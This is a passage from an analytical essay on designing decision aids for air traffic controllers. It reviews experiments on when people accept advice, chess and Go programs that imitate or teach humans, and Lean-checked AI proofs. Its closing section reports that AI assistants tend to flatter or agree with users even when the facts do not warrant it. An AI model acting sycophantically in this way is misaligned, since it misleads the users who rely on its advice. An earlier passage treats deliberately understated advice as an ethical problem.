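It is worrying that people relied least on the 40% model, because the table shows it was by far the better check. It contradicted all six popular mistakes, and whenever it agreed with the popular answer, that answer was right. The model that always agreed gave no warning of any of the six mistakes. However, the 40% model was right in only half of the disagreements, so following it blindly would have gained people nothing.

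This experiment is also a short test of Westin's suggestion that an aid should match its users first and improve on their methods later. Agreement did make people more willing to take later advice, but perhaps not by enough for this approach to beat halfway advice. The earlier calculation assumed that a period of replays would raise acceptance of the best solution from 16% to 56%. If people's switching rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is a guess, an increase of half a standard deviation would raise acceptance by 15 points, to only 31%. An aid that then recommended the best solution would gain 0.31 per advisory. Halfway advice gained 0.345 from the first day, so the aid would never catch up, however short the matching period was.

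Telling people the model's accuracy largely removed the effect of agreement. In a second experiment, Lu and Yin told 466 new participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. Reliance then depended on the stated accuracy, and earlier agreement had no significant effect of its own. Among people told 80%, those who had seen less agreement relied on the model slightly more, though this difference could be due to chance. Lu and Yin suggest that people may begin to doubt their own judgement when they learn that a model that often contradicted them was usually right.

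These participants still rated the agreeable 80% model as more competent and reliable than the disagreeable one, even though they didn't follow it more. A designer who relied on a survey of these users would have wrongly expected them to follow the agreeable model more.

Publishing an aid's accuracy therefore seems a simple remedy, at least for problems with right answers. It would be more useful to publish how often the aid is right when its user is wrong, because overall accuracy doesn't show whether the two make the same errors. All three models in the first experiment would have had the same published accuracy of 70%, but they were right in 0%, 50% and 100% of the cases their users got wrong.

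People's confidence in their own answers also matters. In a third experiment, with 402 people, Lu and Yin varied whether people agreed and disagreed with the model on cases they felt sure about. Disagreement on those cases reduced reliance among people who had also agreed with the model on cases they felt sure about, but not among people who had agreed with it mostly on cases they found doubtful. Novices might therefore miss a sign that their aid is unreliable. This evidence is weaker than the rest because Lu and Yin analysed only 308 of the participants. They dropped the others to even out the level of agreement between groups, which partly undoes the random assignment.

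Lu and Yin recommend that designers maximise agreement where users are both confident and correct. This selective matching would build acceptance without copying users' mistakes. But designers have to know where users are correct, as they do for the advisers fitted to an expert's weak areas.

### Advice made easier to take

Another way to improve acceptance is to bring advice closer to what people find intuitive. Elmalech, Sarne and colleagues (2015) tested this in *When Suboptimal Rules* with 300 online participants and two games whose best answers most people find hard to believe. In each game, 50 people received no advice, 50 received optimal advice, and 50 received advice that the researchers had made worse but more plausible.

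In one game, the player offers to buy a company whose value to its owner is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer above it. The company is worth x times as much to the player. Someone who offers $O will succeed with probability O/100, and the companies they succeed in buying will be worth O/2 to their owners on average. So

expected profit = (O/100) × (x × O/2 − O) = O² × (x − 2)/200

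If x is below 2, every positive offer loses money on average, so the best offer is $0. If x is above 2, the best offer is $100. Players find this strange because the company is worth more to them than to its owner whenever x is above 1, and because the best offer jumps from $0 to $100 at x = 2. Without advice, only 3% of offers were optimal.

The easier advice smoothed out the jump. The table applies the researchers' formulas to four values of x.

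| x | Best offer | Easier advice | Expected profit from the best offer | Expected profit from the easier advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | $0 | $11 | $0 | −$0.23 |
| 1.8 | $0 | $26 | $0 | −$0.66 |
| 2.2 | $100 | $86 | $10.00 | $7.44 |
| 2.8 | $100 | $98 | $40.00 | $38.27 |

Most of these compromises are cheap. At x = 1.6, the easier advice costs 23 cents, while an offer of $60 loses $7.20, and 36% of the players without advice offered at least that much. At x = 2.2, the compromise gives up a quarter of the profit, so it is worthwhile only if many more players follow it.

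When x was above 2, 64% of offers were within $10 of the best offer with the easier advice, compared with 43% with the optimal advice. When x was below 2, the figures were 40% and 35%. Average expected profits were also higher with the easier advice.

In the other game, players estimated the probability that at least two students in a class share a birthday. It is 57% for a class of 25 and 97% for a class of 51, which is higher than most people guess. The easier advice understated the probability, especially for class sizes where it rises fastest. With correct advice, between 28% and 38% of answers were still off by more than 20 percentage points, depending on the class size, compared with between 16% and 32% with the understated advice.

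The evidence that the easier advice was better is weaker than it looks. Elmalech and colleagues report that the three groups differed significantly in both games, but they don't report a separate test of easier against optimal advice. The group without advice did so much worse than the others that it could account for much of the significance. The researchers also chose the formulas somewhat arbitrarily, as a proof of concept, so other compromises might do better or worse.

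People seem to judge a piece of advice partly by the adviser's other advice. At x = 1 and x = 3, both groups received the same, optimal advice, but players in the easier-advice group made better offers. Elmalech and colleagues think these players had come to trust the adviser. An adviser that only ever recommends $0 or $100 may also look broken.

These results support compromise more than matching. The easier advice followed what people in general find intuitive, so everyone with the same x received the same recommendation, whatever they had offered before. The birthday version also has an ethical problem, because an understated probability is a false statement. The company version largely avoids this problem, since an offer of $11 is only a slightly poor recommendation. An air traffic aid could reasonably recommend a turn slightly longer than necessary, but it should not misreport the resulting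 separation.

### Practice without the aid

People can do better with advice without learning anything. In both of Elmalech and colleagues' games, the adviser stayed until the end, so the games measured accuracy but not learning.

In *Precise or Broad?*, Blaettchen and Sinchaisri used an electric car charging game in two experiments to test how people performed during and after receiving advice. Much as McLaughlin and Sinchaisri found, precise advice helped most while it was available, but broad advice could hold up better after it was removed. This was particularly true when the new environment differed substantially, but not completely, from the old one.

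Their model explains this result by what people can carry over to a later task without advice, namely the remembered answer and the understanding gained from effort. Effort adds more value to broad advice than to precise advice, which works with little effort, so people who receive broad advice think harder. If δ is how much the new task differs from the old one, from 0 to 1, the model multiplies the value of the remembered answer by (1 − δ)² and the value of the understanding by (1 − δ). The remembered answer therefore loses its value faster as the tasks become less alike.

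With Blaettchen and Sinchaisri's illustrative parameters, people choose correctly 50.5% of the time while they have precise advice and 48% while they have broad advice. Precise advice leaves them slightly better off if the later task is identical (73% against 70%), but broad advice is better if the later task is half different (37% against 34%). Neither helps if it is completely different. These differences are small and the result depends on the parameters, but the pattern matches the experiments.

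This reasoning supports the charge of entrenchment if familiar advice takes the least effort to follow. But Blaettchen and Sinchaisri varied how precise the advice was, not how familiar, so they didn't test this directly.

An aid can also adjust how much help it gives rather than what it recommends. Harvard's engineering school (SEAS) reported in 2026 that Buçinca, Gajos and Malaya had built an aid that shows a full recommendation, gives a partial explanation or withholds the answer. It learned which to do by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and keeps those that score well on an objective. Its choice depended on the person's skill at the task, the AI model's confidence, and the person's "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy thinking hard.

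In two online experiments, 316 and 964 participants chose suitable exercise for fictitious patients. Those with an aid designed to improve accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than those who always received a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, the person and the aid together did better than either alone. The researchers also trained a version to promote learning, but the school's report gives no results for what people learned.

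Personalising the timing of advice is promising because the aid can suit its user without copying the user's solutions. For example, it could ask a controller who tends to accept advice unchecked to think about the problem before seeing the recommendation. The designer could still make the recommendation as good as possible.

### When the computer's suggestion comes first

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested the effect of early route suggestions on 30 airline pilots. Each pilot worked through four cases in which a flight had bad weather ahead. Ten pilots sketched their own routes on a map while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Ten others could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten had both tools, and a suggested route was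 already on the screen when each case began.

In the third case, the computer treated the weather forecast as certain, so it suggested a risky route between two severe thunderstorms over Texas that might have grown together. Four of the ten pilots who saw this suggestion at the start chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask for suggestions and one of the ten who could only sketch. This pattern fits the idea that people are more likely to accept a suggestion they see early, but the groups were tiny. If the design made no difference, a gap at least as large as four against one would still occur about 30% of the time.

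Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's suggestion at the start worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five of the sketchers and three of those who could ask for suggestions. But several of the ten drew a better route to the west, rejected it because of moderate turbulence late in the flight, and then took the computer's route by default. They had looked for a reason to reject their own route and had not examined the computer's as critically. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route. So designers can't assume that users who explore alternatives will catch an aid's poor suggestions.

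The first case gives stronger evidence of how suggestions change people's thinking. In each of the groups with access to suggestions, nine out of ten pilots chose the computer's route, which passed close to a forecast storm. Only two of the sketchers chose it, and six stayed further north. The difference was statistically significant, and Layton and colleagues trace it to one point on the route. The sketchers had to choose the next leg there, so they zoomed in, saw how close the storm was, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Pilots who received a finished route mostly looked at it on a map of the whole country, where it seemed fine.

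Both routes were reasonable in that case, but early suggestions can also prevent mistakes. In the second case, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes went south of a storm into headwinds, using about 3% more fuel and taking about eight minutes longer. All ten pilots who saw the suggestion at the start went north. In the third case, one pilot who sketched his own route went so far around the weather that he used 24% more fuel than a sensible route required.

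Whether to show suggestions first therefore depends heavily on how often the aid is right. Suppose that every sound suggestion saves four pilots in ten from an eight-minute delay, as in the second case, and that every poor one misleads an extra three in ten, as in the third. If 95% of suggestions are sound, showing them first is worthwhile only if following a poor one is less bad than a delay of about 3.4 hours. An airline might well consider flying between two growing thunderstorms worse than that. This calculation assumes that the results from very small groups are accurate, and fewer than four pilots in ten would make a mistake on most weather problems.

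We can't tell from the experiment whether the same suggestions would have done less harm if the pilots had seen them later, because the sketchers never saw any. Layton and colleagues propose having the computer offer the best route on each side of the storm, so that users have to compare them. They warn that users might still fixate on the routes offered and miss a better one.

### Criticism after the user has decided

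A critiquing system lets the user do the work and comments when it detects a problem. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested one (*The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, 1995) with medical technologists, the laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood. Technologists who used it made significantly fewer misdiagnoses across four test cases than those with no decision support (p < 0.000005).

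The system also seemed to help when its knowledge was inadequate, although this was only a trend. In the flight-planning case where the computer's knowledge was also inadequate, pilots who saw its suggestion first did, if anything, worse than those who never saw one. Guerlain and colleagues' explanation is that people who have done the task themselves have a basis for judging the computer's advice.

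Because the other group had no aid, some of the benefit may have come from the computer's expertise and not from its timing. The researchers' pilot study with 32 certified technologists, reported in *Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, posted online in 2020), separates the two better. It compared a system that criticised the technologists' work with one that completed parts of the task for them on request. Technologists made 29% more errors with the system that did parts of the task.

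A user who answers before seeing the aid's answer provides an independent check on it. Suppose a user working alone picks the wrong one of two options in 20% of cases, an aid does so in 5%, and their errors are unrelated. If the user answers first, the two disagree in 23% of cases, and both are wrong in 1%, where the error goes unnoticed because their answers match. If the user instead sees the aid's answer first and adopts it without thinking 60% of the time, unnoticed errors rise to 3.4% of cases and disagreements fall to about 9%.

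Those extra disagreements are useful only if the user settles them well. A user who always sides with the aid has a 5% error rate whether they answer before or after seeing the advice. A user who settles nine out of ten disagreements correctly has a 3.3% error rate if they answer first and 4.3% if they see the advice first.

People may not judge well between their own answer and a model's when the two differ. Lu and Yin's participants all answered before seeing the model's advice, yet those who had seen the model agree with them more often still followed more of its mistakes. Answering first also does little to correct habitual errors when the aid is a copy of its user.

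### What answering first costs in busy traffic

None of these researchers measured how long answering first takes, although Layton and colleagues note that searching for a route unaided could use up time and attention when time is short. The delay itself may not matter much for a single conflict. In the right-angle crossing, a turn of about 10 degrees is enough if the controller acts five minutes before the crossing point. Waiting another 30 seconds raises the required turn to about 11 degrees, and waiting two minutes raises it to about 17.

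The demand on the controller's attention is a bigger problem. Suppose a conflict comes up every two minutes, and a controller needs 30 seconds to find a solution but 6 seconds to check one. Finding every solution would take a quarter of the controller's time, while checking the aid's solutions would take a twentieth. A critic adds little to the work controllers do without an aid, since it need only alert them when it detects a problem. But it doesn't reduce that work, and reducing it was one of the main arguments for familiar advice.

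The designer could ask for the controller's answer first only when traffic is light. But if MUFASA's controllers accepted more advice in busy scenarios because they had less time to evaluate it, busy traffic is when an independent check is most needed. The designer could instead ask first in a random tenth of conflicts, which would add about 2.4 seconds per conflict on average, using the same illustrative times. The other nine tenths would have no independent check, but controllers would stay in practice and the designer would learn how often they and the aid make the same mistakes.

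### From a single session to a professional habit

The pilots in Layton and colleagues' study spent about three hours on it, half of that time in training. Lu and Yin's participants made 30 predictions, and the players in the company game made 10 offers. A controller might receive more than 30 advisories in a week.

Some of the effects probably appear quickly, since a finished route on the screen changes where a pilot looks and can do so every time it is displayed. Experience may not protect pilots much from these effects. The pilots averaged 9,300 hours of airline flying, and Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between experience and performance, though with 30 pilots they could have missed a modest one.

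It's harder to say whether the effect of agreement would last. People recruited online have no professional habits in predicting speed dates, so the model's predictions agreed with opinions they had only just formed. Controllers may be more confident, and so more easily put off by an aid that contradicts them. But they talk to colleagues and see an aid's failures over months. In Lu and Yin's second experiment, participants given even one piece of information about accuracy were guided by that instead of by agreement.

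These experiments offer the least evidence on the charge of entrenchment. Blaettchen and Sinchaisri measured what people did after losing advice on a game they had only just learned. A controller who loses an aid after two years returns to a job learned long before, with skills that may have faded. To test for this, researchers would have to compare controllers' unaided decisions before and after months of using an aid, alongside those of a similar group who never had it.

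## Imitating people and advising them beyond their own ability

A designer can train a program to predict what people do or to reach a goal. A chess program trained to predict a player's moves scores well when it names the move the player made, even if that move was a blunder, while one trained to win is scored on winning, whether or not a person would have played that way. In the air traffic trials, the personal and group models were predictors, and the optimised models were designed to reach a goal.

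The controller's problem is therefore an example of a general one. An aid that imitates its user inherits the user's limits, while one that pursues a goal can find solutions the user can't judge. The more the aid's ability exceeds the user's, the harder its solutions are to judge. Controllers can at least see whether a turn keeps two aircraft apart, but someone taking advice from a much stronger chess program often can't tell whether a move is brilliant or the result of a malfunction.

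Board games are useful for studying this because researchers can measure how good a move is. Programs far stronger than any person estimate each side's chance of winning, so researchers can judge a move by how much it lowers the player's chance. Nobody has a comparable measure for a controller's turn.

The best-known example of a good move that looked wrong comes from Go. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, beat the world champion Lee Sedol, and its 37th move in the second game surprised Lee and the commentators. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, so an aid that predicted human moves would almost never have recommended it. AlphaGo had learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and played against itself. *How Artificial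 Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that a later version of AlphaGo beat the world's top player, Ke Jie, 3–0, and that AlphaGo Zero beat that version by 89 games to 11 a few months later. AlphaGo Zero clearly didn't need human games, but it also had a better design, so the score doesn't show how much they had held the older program back.

### A chess program that plays like people

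McIlroy-Young and colleagues' *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a program that predicts human chess moves. Maia uses the design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, but was trained on human games. Strong chess programs predicted human moves poorly, and Maia did much better. Its designers could also tune it to a particular skill level by training each version on games between Lichess players with similar ratings. A Lichess rating of 1100 is roughly the 20th percentile and 1900 the 83rd.

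Maia chooses the same move as the human player over half the time, from an average of more than 30 legal moves, according to *Modeling the Centaur* (2024). It also reproduces some human biases. Compared with Leela, a strong open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, it prefers captures and checks and makes fewer moves on the edges of the board. People also tend to overlook backward moves, but Maia avoids them no more than Leela does. A player who took advice from a Maia of the same rating would mostly get sensible, familiar moves, but also some of the mistakes they already make.

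Maia remained the standard for several years. In 2025, *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* still used it as the baseline and reported a 25% improvement over it.

Later versions of Maia imitate individual players. The designers start with a general model and train it further on one person's games. Chess suits this approach better than air traffic control does, because a single game can contain more decisions than the 36 conflicts MAHALO had for each controller.

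### How a copy of weak players can outplay them

A model that imitates people can outperform them. Goldberg's models of clinicians did modestly better than the clinicians because they applied the clinicians' own rules more consistently. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found a larger improvement in chess.

Zhang and colleagues trained programs to continue the written records of chess games from Lichess, one character at a time. One program saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300, and a third up to 1500. The researchers didn't tell the programs the rules or reward them for winning. They then rated each program by having it play 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three reduced levels. The first two programs reached a rating of about 1500. That put the first program about 500 points above the best players it had learned from, an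 advantage that should give it a score of about 95% against them. The third program did not exceed the ratings of the players it had learned from.

The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a program plays each move about as often as people do, blunders included. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such a program cannot beat the best player in its data. At a temperature close to 0, the program plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability, which amounts to a vote among all the players in its data. Weak players often play reasonably until they blunder at a key moment, but they don't all make the same blunder, so the vote goes to a better move.

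The measurements fit this explanation. Lowering the temperature raised the program's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. The program was still far from expert, and chose Stockfish's top-ranked move only 30% of the time.

A vote can also combine the knowledge of people who are good at different things. For example, three controllers might each always solve a different type of conflict correctly and pick at random from four options for the other two types. Each of them is right half the time. For any given conflict, the right option gets 50% of their choices and each wrong option about 17%, so a model that picks the most common choice is right every time, without being told which controller is good at which type.

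But picking the most common move doesn't correct mistakes that most people make. If 60% of players fall for the same trap, a model that imitates them faithfully will fall for it 60% of the time, and one that picks the most common move will fall for it every time. Voting makes the mistake more frequent because nothing in the record of moves shows that the popular move is bad.

Shared mistakes may also explain why the third program didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random slips, but that random slips alone don't explain the gap between 1500-rated and 2000-rated players. Stronger players in their data did choose less varied moves. This evidence is indirect because they could measure variety only in positions that occur in many games, which are mostly openings.

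Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) continued this work with simulated experts in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They distinguish three ways an imitator can outperform its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. Denoising corresponds roughly to outvoting individual experts' mistakes, and selection to relying on whichever expert knows the subject. Generalisation is more ambitious, because the model must combine different experts' knowledge to answer questions that none of them could.

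So imitation is not strictly limited to human level. But Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that a human expert could not. To learn that a universally popular move is bad, a program needs information besides people's choices, such as who won the game.

### Strong programs that allow for a weaker partner

A program that pursues a goal can avoid mistakes that people share, but its advice may leave users in situations they can't handle. Chess players know the experience of trying a move recommended by a strong program and then having no idea how to follow it up. *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes attempts to build programs that play strongly but leave a weaker partner in positions they can manage.

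The researchers tested the chess programs in two team games. In the tag-team game, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and the two can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses which one to move and where. The weak partner was always a program too, usually the version of Maia that imitates 1100-rated players.

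The opposing team paired the same Maia with Leela, which played at a rating of around 3050. Hamade and colleagues compared three adapted programs:

- A look-ahead program considers every way the next two coin tosses could fall, uses models of the other players to predict their moves, and picks the move with the best average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it picks the piece that gives its partner the best average result.
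- A retrained Leela learned from 10,000 games played by teams of Leela and Maia.
- A searching Maia examines future positions, but uses only Maia's judgement of which moves are likely and how good they are.

The table gives each one's share of the points, with draws counting half. A strong partner no better than Leela would score 50%.

| Strong partner | Tag team | Hand and brain | Ordinary chess against Leela |
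|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead program | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| Retrained Leela | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Searching Maia | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| Plain Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

The last column is for the tag-team versions. The standard errors are half a point for the adapted programs' team results and up to 1.5 points for the rest, so all three adapted programs clearly beat Leela as partners, even though Leela easily beat them in ordinary chess. The searching Maia is the most striking case. It almost never took a point from Leela on its own but was the best partner in hand and brain.

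Plain Maia's poor results show that weakness alone doesn't make a good partner. Hamade and colleagues also tested complete agreement in hand and brain by letting the weak Maia choose its own moves unguided. It scored 40% against the team with Leela, so matching the weak player perfectly was worse than giving it guidance from Leela that ignored its weaknesses. Guidance that allowed for those weaknesses worked best.

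In its tag-team games, the look-ahead program gave up some strength in its own moves, which lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points each, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its weak partner lost only 3.37 points per move, while Leela's weak partner lost 4.21.

Much of this advantage came from confusing the weak player on the other team. A version of the look-ahead program that only set traps scored 62.5%, and one designed only to help its partner scored 57.0%. In hand and brain, the searching Maia caused its own partner to play slightly worse moves, but made up for it by causing the opponents more trouble. Controllers have no opponents to trick, so the 57.0% is a better guide to what this kind of design could do for them.

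The individual versions of Maia were useful for predicting what a partner would do after the advice, a use that strategic conformance doesn't suggest. Hamade and colleagues paired a look-ahead program with models of two players, rated 1650 and 1950, and gave the program either a general Maia or its partner's model. With the partner's model, the program's score rose from 57% to 68% for one player and from 53% to 66.5% for the other, give or take about 2 points. The program still chose the advice, but it could use the predictions to avoid positions that this partner would mishandle. An air traffic aid could use a controller's past decisions in the same way, to recommend turns that the controller's usual next instruction would complete safely.

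These gains may be smaller with real people. The program's predictions were as good as they could be, because its partner was the same model it used to make them. A real player would depart from the model on many moves. When Hamade and colleagues used a general Maia to predict 23 different individual models, the median score fell to 53.3%, though 18 of the 23 results were still significantly above 50%. The look-ahead program designed for Maia scored only 44% when its partner was a cut-down version of Stockfish, which was equally weak but had a quite different style. Hamade and colleagues say the next step is to run experiments with human players.

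### What Go players learned from stronger programs

Users can also get better at understanding advice that is beyond them. Go allows a long-term test of this because there are decades of game records from before and after superhuman programs appeared. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. For each of the first 60 moves in a game, the study used the superhuman program KataGo to estimate how much lower the player's chance of winning was than it would have been with KataGo's choice.

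The quality of Go play had barely changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017. Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier recorded game contains.

| Type of move | Average quality before, relative to familiar moves before | Average quality after, on the same scale |
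|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0 | +0.60 |
| Novel | −0.61 | +0.50 |

Novel moves improved by 1.11 percentage points of winning chance and familiar ones by 0.60, as worked out from the paper's regression. Novel moves had been over half a point worse than familiar ones and ended up only slightly worse, so novelty by itself still wasn't an advantage.

Shin and colleagues found several signs that players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. So did moves 21 to 50, by which point nearly every game has reached a position no one has seen before. Replies also improved when the opponent had just departed from the program's preferred line, where a memorised sequence would not have helped.

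The study has no comparison group, so something else that changed around 2016 could have contributed. A separate study, summarised in *Computers and chess masters*, partly fills this gap. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and didn't improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Using a program to grade people who have studied with similar programs is also somewhat circular. KataGo is so much stronger than any professional that its estimates are probably sound, but a move that is excellent for a player as strong as KataGo can still be hard for a person to follow up.

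The most important difference from air traffic control is that the Go players studied with the programs in private, with time to explore why a surprising move worked, and then played without help. A controller with 15 seconds to accept or reject an advisory has no such opportunity. The Go results therefore support using unfamiliar solutions in training, but are weaker evidence of how controllers would respond to them in live traffic.

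Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, studied more than 118,000 games from 1600 to 2024 and found that AI disrupted how players open the game only modestly and briefly. This doesn't contradict the improvement that Shin and colleagues found over the first 60 moves, because Beheim concentrated on the first two, where there may have been little left to discover. Beheim also found that the variety of openings has recently declined, alongside a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. It isn't clear that AI is responsible, but if everyone learns from the same few programs, better advice could lead players to adopt the same style and make the same mistakes.

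### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Go players worked out for themselves what they could learn from the programs. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) instead looked inside AlphaZero for chess ideas that human players lack. They published a revised version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

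AlphaZero chooses moves by exploring possible continuations. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it selected with ones it had explored and rejected. They then searched for a direction in the program's internal activity that was consistently stronger, or consistently weaker, in the selected continuation. They treated each such direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it was both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if another program got better at similar positions after seeing examples of it, and novel if it captured something in AlphaZero's games that was missing from human games.

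In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's weakened king, and most players would capture a pawn with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats its queen and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. This eases the attack on the king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved more puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before.

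That is encouraging, but the evidence is slight. Each grandmaster had only 36 to 48 puzzles, so a few lucky guesses would noticeably change a score. The researchers compared the grandmasters only with their own earlier performance, so some of the gain may have come from practice with an unusual type of puzzle. The marking counted agreement with AlphaZero as success, so it couldn't show whether the grandmasters understood the plans or had just learned to expect quiet, roundabout moves. The grandmasters were also among the best players in the world, the people most likely to grasp an idea slightly beyond human chess.

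There is some evidence that strong chess programs and people share enough ideas for teaching to work. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human concepts had counterparts inside AlphaZero, although it had not been trained on human games. However, the overlap may be smaller in the parts of a program that make it strong. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program, which plays at grandmaster strength. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50–65% in the deeper layers that account for its strength.

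### Accepting a proof before understanding it

Users who can't recognise a good solution and have no time to learn why it is good need another reason to accept it, such as the aid's record. After AlphaGo's victories, professional Go players had good reason to take its strange moves seriously. But a record only shows that an aid is usually right, and the user has to decide whether to accept a particular piece of advice. A checker can help if it can test that advice without relying on whatever produced it.

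Mathematics had a clear example in November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The question concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables have many more terms, but the only difference is still in the signs. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no sequence of additions and multiplications does the same for permanents, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains. Anthropic's proof shows that for a table with n rows, the number of operations must grow at least as fast as

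exp(c × (log n)^(4/3))

for some positive constant c. That eventually exceeds any fixed power of n.

Scott Aaronson, a leading expert on such questions, accepted both proofs within a day, though he admitted in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that he understood little of the techniques so far. He accepted them because both came with versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In his view, this certifies them well beyond what a mathematical journal would normally demand. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen responded similarly to an AI proof of a theorem that Yuen had left open in 2016. Yuen had not yet studied the proof but presumed it was correct, partly because it reportedly had a Lean version.

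A mathematician can accept a proof that Lean has checked without recognising the style of argument, trusting the company that produced it, or following a single step. Someone still has to read the statement that was proved. As a Chinese news report, 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), points out, Lean can't check whether the formal theorem is the one that people meant, with the right definitions and no missing conditions. Reading the statement is much less work than reading the whole proof, which in Anthropic's case runs to 70 pages and 73,000 lines of Lean.

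### What a checker could establish about a turn

A conflict resolution seems well suited to the same treatment. A computer can calculate the closest point of approach much faster than a controller can read the advisory, and the calculation is the same whether or not the turn is familiar.

But MUFASA's controllers were already assured that every advisory was safe, and they still rejected 43% of their colleagues' solutions. Controllers evidently want more from a solution than separation, so they will not accept one just because a checker confirms separation.

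Some of what they want can be calculated. In the right-angle crossing, aircraft A needs to turn just over 10 degrees to pass 5 miles behind aircraft B if everything goes to plan. The table shows what happens to that turn when it doesn't.

| What goes wrong | Closest point of approach |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.0 miles |
| A starts its turn 30 seconds late | 4.5 miles |
| A turns 2 degrees too little | 4.0 miles |
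| B flies 20 knots slower than expected | 4.0 miles |
| All three | 2.6 miles |

A checker could require 5 miles of separation even when all three happen together. The turn would need to be about 15.4 degrees, which adds about 2.5 miles to A's route instead of 1.1. On a normal day, the aircraft would pass 7.6 miles apart. A controller who likes to keep seven or eight miles between aircraft may therefore be making a reasonable allowance for errors that the "optimal" advice leaves out. If the checker includes and displays the same allowance, the controller has less reason to add their own.

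However, someone has to choose the list of things that can go wrong. A checker can confirm that a turn still works with a late pilot and a slow aircraft, but not that the list includes every problem that matters. A third aircraft might swerve to avoid a storm, or the flight data might be wrong in a way nobody expected. Agent Mallard's simulations have the same limitation. Lean proofs don't, because a theorem states all its conditions and nothing outside them can make the proof fail.

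Workload is even harder to check. A program can count the instructions a solution requires and the minutes until the aircraft are clear of each other. But whether a controller can comfortably give a second instruction three minutes from now depends on the controller and on what else is happening by then. A designer could set a limit on instructions or monitoring time and have the program check it, but the limit would be a guess about what controllers can manage, and the program could not test that guess.

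A checker also has to test the right requirement. Falcon, one of the AI agents in the British tests, would have passed a check for lost separation, but the assessors failed it on safety. Writing down everything that makes a resolution acceptable may be most of the work in air traffic control, whereas experts in mathematics have usually agreed on the exact statement long before anyone proves it.

Advice to a controller also differs from a proved theorem in that the controller has to keep managing the traffic after following it. An unfamiliar turn may pass every check and still leave the traffic in an arrangement the controller has never managed. The designer could test for this by simulating what would happen if the aid failed just after the first turn and the controller continued as usual. This requires a model of the controller, much like the look-ahead chess program's model of its partner.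 The aid could then recommend solutions the controller would never have thought of, and use the controller's habits only to check that he or she could safely take over if the aid failed.

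## Experiments with AI assistants that agree with their users

People often tell an AI assistant such as ChatGPT what they think before asking for its opinion. The assistant then tends to agree with, praise or reassure them, even when the facts don't warrant it. This sycophancy resembles strategic conformance because in both cases the advice follows the user more than it should. Researchers have tested sycophantic assistants on thousands of people but conformal aids on only a few dozen controllers, so the experiments with assistants are useful evidence if the two are similar enough.

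### Past habits and stated opinions

A conformal aid predicts its user's choice from past behaviour, while a sycophantic assistant shifts its answer towards the view the user has just expressed, so the two repeat different errors. Suppose again that the best turn is 20 degrees. A controller usually turns the aircraft by 22 degrees, but this time is about to turn it by 27 by mistake. The conformal aid recommends 22, which removes the one-off mistake but keeps the controller's usual bias. A sycophantic assistant that starts from the best turn and moves halfway towards the controller's proposal recommends 23.5.

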